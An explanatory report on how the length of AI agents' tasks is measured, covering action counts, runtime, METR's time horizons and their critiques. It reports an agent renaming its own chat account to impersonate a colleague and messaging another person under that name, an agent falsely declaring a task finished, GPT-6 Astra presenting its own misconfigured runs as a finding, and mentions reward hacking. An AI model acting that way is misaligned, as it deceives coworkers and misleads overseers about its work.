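# Ways of Measuring How Long-Horizon an AI Agent's Task Is

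## What "long-horizon" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it stops or reaches a limit. Researchers and developers call a task "long-horizon" when it keeps an agent busy for long, but they measure length in different ways. Some count the hours a skilled person would need to do the same work. Others count the agent's actions, the elapsed time, the text the model processes, or the steps that have to wait for earlier ones. The term can also refer to how long an action's consequences take to appear.

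These quantities often rise and fall together, and the difference rarely matters in casual use, but it causes problems in research. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who ran agents on web, operating-system, database and robot-manipulation tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, complain that the field defines horizon inconsistently, which makes findings hard to compare across studies. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to test their agents, do not share a single horizon scale.

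### Agents, scaffolds, actions and runs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The software around the model, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness, passes the model's commands to a browser or a terminal, returns the results, manages what the model can remember, and runs the loop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

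An action is one tool call or one operation on the environment, such as a click, a terminal command or a chat message. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last, whether or not it succeeds. Some papers call a run an episode or a trajectory.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated software company with a code repository, shared files, a project tracker and a chat system, along with 175 tasks of the kind its staff might do. A second language model plays the colleagues in the chat. The main scaffold tested, OpenHands, gives the agent a terminal, a Python interpreter and a browser. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the history of the run and the latest observation, and the model replies with its next action. Because the scaffold resends the history each time, a run's total token use grows faster than its number of actions.

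Even an action has no fixed size. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents on the same 16 work tasks. The recordings of people averaged 5,831 mouse and keyboard events, which the researchers reduced to 981 actions by merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. The agents averaged 34 actions. Much of the gap comes from how actions were recorded, because a person's action might be typing a short phrase while an agent's might be writing a whole file. Action counts also relate differently to model calls from one agent to another. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per model call, while Claude Opus 4.6 always issued exactly one. GPT-5.4's runs therefore look about half as long when measured in calls instead of actions, while Opus 4.6's look the same length either way.

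### The run with the renamed account

One run from the simulated company shows how much the measures can differ. It used Amazon's Nova Pro, a model from 2024. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the run is still useful because its full log is public.

The task was to get the address of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the chat. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. The agent next guessed an address for the repository and one for the company wiki, and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, addressed him as Alex,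 and asked for the repository address. After that, it was prompted to continue 81 times and each time replied that it was waiting for Alex Turner to respond. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the agent's account still under the wrong name.

Xu and colleagues list the case as an example of an agent inventing a shortcut, and say the agent renamed "another user". Wang, Wen and colleagues, who give the detailed account, found in the released log that the agent had renamed the account it was using.

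The table defines each measure and applies it to this run. The entries marked as estimates are rough readings of the task description.

| Measure | What it is | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | How long a skilled person takes to do the task | Estimate: 15 to 30 minutes |
| Minimum action count | The fewest actions with which a task can be completed | Estimate: 6 to 10 |
| Dependency depth | The longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before | Estimate: 4 (ask, receive the address, copy, start the server) |
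| Action count | The actions that the agent takes | 98, including 81 turns of waiting |
| Wall-clock runtime | Elapsed time from start to end, including waiting | 22 minutes |
| Active time | The part of the runtime in which the agent is generating text or acting | No published figure; at most 22 minutes |
| Inference budget | The tokens, money or computing time that the agent may spend | No published figure |
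| External changes | Changes to systems outside the agent's own workspace | 2: the new account name and the misdirected message |
| Consequence delay | The time between an action and the appearance of its effects | Almost none for the name, which showed in the directory |
| Detection delay | The time between an action and the moment someone notices that it was wrong | Longer than the run: nobody noticed during it |
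| Reversal window | The time after an action during which its effects can still be undone | Open throughout for the name; effectively none for the message |

The human completion time is an estimate because Xu et al. lacked the resources to time professionals on their tasks. The range assumes that the colleague, Alex Turner, answers promptly and that the server starts without much trouble. If Turner were at lunch, a person would take far longer to finish the task, even though it would involve the same amount of work.

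The 81 waiting turns complicate several of the measures. The model generated new text in each one, so the time it spent writing counts as active time, although the agent was doing nothing useful. A scaffold that paused until a reply arrived could have produced the same 22 minutes of runtime with only 17 actions. The run's length in actions therefore depends partly on how its scaffold handles waiting.

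The run took about as much time as a person might need for the whole job, but perhaps ten times as many actions as the job required. It made only two external changes, which Wang, Wen and colleagues regard as the part that matters.

### What the task requires, what happened, and what the agent can manage

Some of the confusion arises because people speak of the horizon of a task, a run or an agent, and mean a different kind of thing each time.

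Chen and colleagues apply "long-horizon" only to tasks. They define the horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to get from the starting state to completion, regardless of who attempts the task. They distinguish it from two properties that are often given the same label: long context, which concerns how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and long-term memory, which concerns whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. An agent with a short context can complete a long task if its scaffold keeps summarising its progress, and an agent with a very long context may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

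A run also has a length, which anyone with the log can measure. Wang, Wen and colleagues call this the realized horizon and give it several components: passes through the loop, tool calls, tokens, elapsed time, external changes, participating agents and sessions. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies, or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions, and they don't use any single component as the definition. Their definition captures something a count misses, but it doesn't provide a number for ranking tasks.

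The best-known figure for an agent is its time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. A time horizon is the human completion time at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. It describes the agent's ability in units of human working time. METR gives a GPT-5 agent a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which does not mean that the agent works for that long or can safely go unattended for that long. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

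Most of the measures in the table fall under one of these headings. Human completion time, minimum action count and dependency depth describe the task. Action count, runtime, active time and tokens spent describe the run, while the inference budget is a limit set before the run begins. The delays and the reversal window depend on the particular action and its surroundings, including whether anybody is watching. None of the measures in the table describes the agent's ability, and a single run would hardly be enough to estimate it. METR fits its estimate of ability to six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks.

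### Required length and realized length

In the renamed-account run, a short task produced a long run. This can happen when an agent retries failed actions. Suppose a task requires 20 actions, each attempt at an action works with probability *p*, and the agent repeats a failed action until it works. Each action then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the whole run averages 20/*p* attempts, or 80 if *p* = 0.25. A run can also reach 80 attempts if 19 actions work the first time and the remaining one takes 61 attempts.

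Wang, Wen and colleagues cite this growth from 20 to 80 operations as evidence that observed length often reflects error. Wang, Bai and colleagues make the same point with an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it. They see this as repeated failure at a short-horizon task, so they define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal agent would need to finish it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, from the search to the checkout, however many attempts a particular agent makes.

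For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), two computer science graduate students worked out that minimum by hand for 369 computer tasks. They wrote down the necessary steps, then carried them out in the test environment to confirm that they earned a passing score. Many of the tasks were short. Those in the email program Thunderbird needed 6.7 steps on average, and those in the code editor VS Code needed 3.6. These minimums reflect how people would do the tasks, so an agent that writes a script may find a shorter route than any the annotators considered.

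An agent's excess steps can be measured against a reference length, such as the number of steps a person takes. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of office software tasks, people averaged 5.6 steps on simple tasks and 41.4 on complex ones. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on the simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on the complex ones. A person's step count only approximates the minimum, since people also take unnecessary steps.

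Failure accounts for some of the extra steps. Three of the web agents in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-up windows. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) breaks computer tasks into subgoals. Agents took an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed and 18.7 on those they only partly completed. Neither comparison isolates the effect of repetition, because agents are likely to fail more often on harder tasks, which are also likely to require more steps even without repetition.

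Xu and colleagues come closer, since they gave every model the same 175 tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 model calls per task and completed 11.4% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27 and completed 30.3%. In the weaker model's runs, the researchers found loops and aimless exploration.

Failure can also shorten a run. Xu and colleagues thought GPT-4o seemed better than the open model Llama 3.1 at giving up early on tasks it couldn't do, which saved steps and money. In another of their runs, an agent asked whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting her. A run may be short because the agent worked efficiently, gave up early, or mistakenly stopped before the task was done, so run length needs to be read together with the outcome.

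### Why the choice matters for safety

People who deploy agents set limits on them, and each limit relies on some measure of length. A cap of 20 actions on the renamed-account run would have removed nearly all the waiting, but it would not have prevented either external change, because the agent renamed the account and sent the message before the waiting began. A rule that required closer supervision only for tasks that would take a person several hours would not have applied to this task.

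Companies face the same choice of measure in their safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities call for which precautions. An agent may look limited on one measure and highly capable on another, so the choice can decide whether a precaution applies. The choice also affects what people plan to do after a mistake. In this run, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out, restoring the agent's own earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

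## Human completion time and the 50% time horizon

The idea of rating AI in units of human working time slightly predates METR's time horizon. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the researcher Richard Ngo proposed it as an alternative to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed. Ngo defined a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has only time *t*. A 1-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in pictures, a 1-hour AGI at sitting exams and writing short articles, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs and nearly 1-minute AGIs.

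Ngo had several reasons to expect longer tasks to be harder for AI. Even people struggle to stay coherent over long periods. The longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can gather less data.

One commenter objected that what a person does during a month matters a great deal. The commenter expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, but thought a month of original research on a new kind of laser sensor would stay out of reach for language models. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise guess.

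*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, turned the idea into a measurement. Kwa and colleagues wanted one scale for models of very different strength. Benchmarks were going out of date quickly as models approached the top score, and none could usefully compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Human time gives a scale that runs from seconds to days. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues also set a lower bar than Ngo. An agent only has to reach a pass mark on a particular set of tasks, nearly all of them in software, rather than beat most experts at most cognitive tasks.

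### Timing the people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66 tasks to measure models from before 2023. Each of these is a single step lasting 1 to 30 seconds.

The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, are trivial for a programmer. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Software scores all of the tasks. METR wants each task to be one coherent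 piece of work, so it would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

To measure human completion times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Because they have never seen the project before, METR compares their times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than somebody already familiar with the code.

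Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People often failed the harder tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. The researchers dropped the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. One very slow person raises this figure less than an ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. The analysis treats every human time as exact, and ErnestScribbler (2026) disputes this simplification in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

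People can always keep improving their answers to RE-Bench tasks, so METR rates each task at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Testing the agent and fitting the curve

METR first tries a new model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts six independent runs on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the work the task's designers intended. An evaluation takes around 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks.

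The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of passing from the human completion time. METR (2026) gives the formula as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent passes, *t* is the task's human completion time, and *h* and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. The formula is easier to follow when rewritten in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

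*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)ᵝ

When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption.

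Suppose METR tested an imaginary agent on just three tasks, with these results:

| Task | Times of the people who succeeded | Geometric mean | Agent's passes in six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 min, 25 min | 15 min | 5 |
| B | 30 min, 1 h, 2 h | 1 h | 3 |
| C | 3 h, 5 h 20 min | 4 h | 1 |

The agent's odds of passing are 5 to 1 on task A, even on task B and 1 to 5 on task C. Task B takes one hour, so *h* is one hour. Task A is a quarter as long as task B and the odds of passing it are five times as high, so 4ᵝ = 5 and β is about 1.16.

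An 80% chance of passing means odds of 4 to 1. Solving (60/*t*)ᵝ = 4 with this β gives a *t* of about 18 minutes, which is the agent's 80% time horizon. The same curve gives the agent about an 8% chance of passing an eight-hour task. A second agent with the same one-hour 50% horizon but a much shallower slope, say β = 0.5, would have an 80% horizon of under four minutes.

Real results are never this neat, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly and randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data, refitting the curve each time.

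Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They didn't have enough data to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%.

A predicted success rate of 50% can describe quite different patterns of success. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included the agent's time horizon as measured then. The agent passed about a third of the tasks every time and failed about a third every time. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining third.

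### The hours belong to the person

The formula doesn't include the agent's running time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of independent work, though people often read it that way. If one agent passes a task that takes people 12 hours after running for 20 minutes, and another passes it after ten hours, both get the same credit as long as they stay within METR's limits. Ngo's earlier t-AGI has the same asymmetry, since it compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what a person can do in a fixed amount.

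Confusing an agent's time horizon with its runtime can mislead in either direction. An agent with a 12-hour horizon will often finish a task that takes a human 12 hours much sooner, so somebody who plans to check on it after half a day may find that it stopped long ago. An agent with a short horizon can also run for days on a long queue of small, separate jobs, but that wouldn't show that it could do a single large job.

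A time horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day.

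### From one hour to 27

The horizon was about an hour when METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes on the original tasks. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. A later revision of the original paper, by Kwa and colleagues, added OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They were more confident in this growth rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift every model's result in the same direction.

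The January update shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228. It also retested 14 models and switched to new testing software, though the switch made little difference to the results. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
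| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, although the model had not changed. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. It considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges having no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

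Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them.

METR tested how sensitive that estimate was. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon from about 12 hours to a little over seven, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on RE-Bench. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon to nine hours. The formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few real failures had made the fitted curve shallower and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Results from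 more long tasks would have constrained the curve better.

By May 2026, the suite could no longer measure the strongest models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent fails half the time in order to estimate that length, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

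*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) was METR's next major update and used a harder set of tasks called TH2. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's median forecast from January of 24 hours by the end of 2026, although Cotra had the older suite in mind.

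Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, based on their trend, was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. Growing from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings. If the recent pace continued, that would take nine or ten months, and models would reach the one-month horizon around September 2027.

The 27-hour figure does not cover work that depends on judgement, which METR tested separately. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, although the newest models did better than those from a year earlier.

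The human times for TH2 combine timed attempts with estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover both "difficulty estimation" and baselining, METR's term for timing people on the tasks. Newsroom America also says the added tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. METR was already estimating the times for most long tasks in January, when it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. A researcher judged the length of the others, sometimes after consulting an expert.

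Cost is one likely reason. If people succeeded about half the time, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, METR would need around six attempts to time three successful completions of a single task. For a 27-hour task, that is about 160 hours of paid professional work if failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

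## How well human time measures difficulty

A time horizon is a sound measure of ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, which isn't guaranteed. Copying 500 addresses into a spreadsheet might take a person an afternoon and an agent a few seconds, while an agent can fail to find the right button in a cluttered window that a person would spot in a moment.

Human time is a good guide overall to the difficulty of METR's software tasks. In October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that longer tasks were generally harder, but for tasks of two to 30 minutes, knowing the length barely helped predict whether an AI would pass.

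### A flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen dropped that assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam question is probably hard if strong students miss it, and a student is probably strong if they answer hard questions. The method estimates both things at once. In its simplest form,

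log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − β*d*

where *p* is the chance that an AI passes a task, *a* is the AI's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for every AI. The difficulty is

*d* = *f*(log *t*) + *u* + *v*

where *t* is the human completion time and *f* is a smooth curve that never falls. The term *u* lets a whole family of similar tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests, and *v* does the same for a single task. METR's assumption amounts to making *f* a straight line.

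The fitted curve was nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, and they look the same size on METR's chart.

To check that the bend was real, the two statisticians repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results they had set aside. The bent curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy scores. Much of the gain came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the two approaches produced nearly the same horizon estimates, so the flat stretch affects the historical trend more than current horizons.

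They also found that METR's published horizons match their estimates of ability, *a*, almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match), but match their own corrected horizons visibly less well. METR's chart may therefore show differences in the AIs' ability more accurately than the length of task each can do.

Tasks of the same length also differ a great deal in difficulty. If METR's curve captured everything that mattered, an AI's repeated runs on a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. The consistent passes and failures that METR saw in GPT-5's results are therefore common across AIs, and rerunning an AI on the same task adds little information.

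Jonas Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. Moss thinks the correction would move forecasts by no more than about a year, since it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. But Fithian and Nguyen's method also allows for such variation, and its curves for the strongest AIs nearly match the simpler formula's, so a tenfold error looks unlikely for those models.

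None of this establishes how the curve behaves beyond 30 hours, where METR's earlier suite ends. The curve could flatten again or steepen, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect the change.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. For the rest, it typically had about four human attempts per task, some of which failed.

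ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in November 2026. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. If all the recorded times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then really be about five hours or about 28. The growth rate would not change, because all the horizons would shift by the same factor.

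METR drops failed attempts, although somebody who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. Kwa lists other judgement calls. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase the average times by about 25%, while timing top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten them. Kwa considers METR's choices reasonable and thinks consistency matters most.

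An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR's most skilled people tended to attempt the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional needs. The newest AIs' horizons would then be too low relative to older ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Kwa's note reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low. Kwa is less worried about the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of ordinary size would have little effect on it.

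### Inferring human time from the models' results

Since timing people is so expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work backwards from the models. They apply item-response theory to the passes and failures of many models across several benchmarks, which gives each task a difficulty score. They then compare the scores of METR's original 170 tasks with the human completion times and fit a straight line:

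log *t* = *m* × difficulty + *c*

The line fits well, and difficulty accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty is associated with a 2.26-fold increase in human time. A straight line can fit this well despite the flat stretch because that stretch covers only about four of the 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours.

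The line lets Liu and colleagues estimate a human time for any task that enough models have attempted. They tried it on tasks including 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and hacking challenges from Cybench, and report that the estimates agree well with the available human times. For SWE-bench Verified, those human times are only broad bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The 50% horizon calculated from the estimates doubles about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper.

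This evidence is useful support for the trend but not fully independent, because the hours come from METR's tasks. *BRIDGE* will also assign a long human time to a task that is quick for people but hard for models, which hides the kind of mismatch that would make human time a poor measure. The method can't reliably score the difficulty of tasks that no model solves, so Liu and colleagues leave out the unsolved Cybench challenges.

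### Newcomers and tidy tasks

Because METR times people who are new to a project, its figures can overstate how much work an agent saves. Suppose a newcomer would take four hours to fix a bug, including three spent learning the code, while the program's regular maintainer would take one. METR would rate the bug as a four-hour task. That is reasonable for an agent that also starts without context, but the agent's fix would save the maintainer only one hour.

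METR's tasks also need little background knowledge, which Kwa's note for METR lists as one of the main differences between the benchmark and real work, along with clearly defined goals and a lack of "messiness". In many jobs, the difficult part is knowing why a colleague made an odd choice last year or which of two conflicting instructions the boss cares about. The tasks don't involve any back-and-forth with a person either. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, so Kwa sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI that completes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that does so alone.

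Automatic scoring may make agents look better than they are. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works with any task that software can score, so models get a lot of practice at the kind of task METR uses. To avoid overestimating them, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training, and Kwa considers that hard. METR's choice of tasks may also bias the results, because it mostly looks for tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two.

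It is also harder to train models for work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

When METR applied its method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

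In some domains, task length barely predicts success. Fithian and Nguyen cite as examples METR's own results on video understanding and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant work. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software work, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa would expect price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and doesn't know why there was no correlation.

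Horizons have nevertheless risen in many domains, which some people take as confirmation of METR's trend. A critic commenting at Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that the comparisons share too many flaws to confirm one another. Many of the human times are annotators' guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of the benchmarks.

### Success rates on delegated work

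AI companies can compare these results with how agents perform on real work from their staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without human help. The first two rows of the table give its success rates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough calculations that apply METR's formula to those rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands.

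| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Success improved most on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and limits growth in the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than any task in either band.

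The hours in these figures are estimates of human effort rather than measured times, and the success rates are also OpenAI's estimates. An earlier OpenAI report, summarised by The Rundown AI, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. If a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% could mean that anywhere from 37% to 57% of all tasks succeeded. In that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half.

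The kind of work seems to affect agents' success more than its length does. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. That gap is 54 percentage points, while the gap between the two length bands in October was 11. However, the two kinds of work may also differ in length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

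The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it, so all of it would fail under a pass-or-fail rule like METR's.

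The models' mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, despite having many examples to follow. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

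Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping tasks once a model can do them keeps the average score down, so the scores probably understate how much of Epoch's work models can do. In November, Hong (2026) still found that none of six models, including newer ones, met Epoch's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

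### Are benchmark horizons too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that workplace data contradict both METR's horizons and the forecasts based on them. Naam compares horizons at 80% success. For the benchmark side, Naam takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and converts it into a METR horizon. The workplace data come from OpenAI's figures and an internal measure in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

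For matched models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models as of September 1, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal 80% horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

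The forecasters had no workplace data to use, so Naam does not accuse them of carelessness. Naam thinks the gap exists because real work is messy, while benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can score. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

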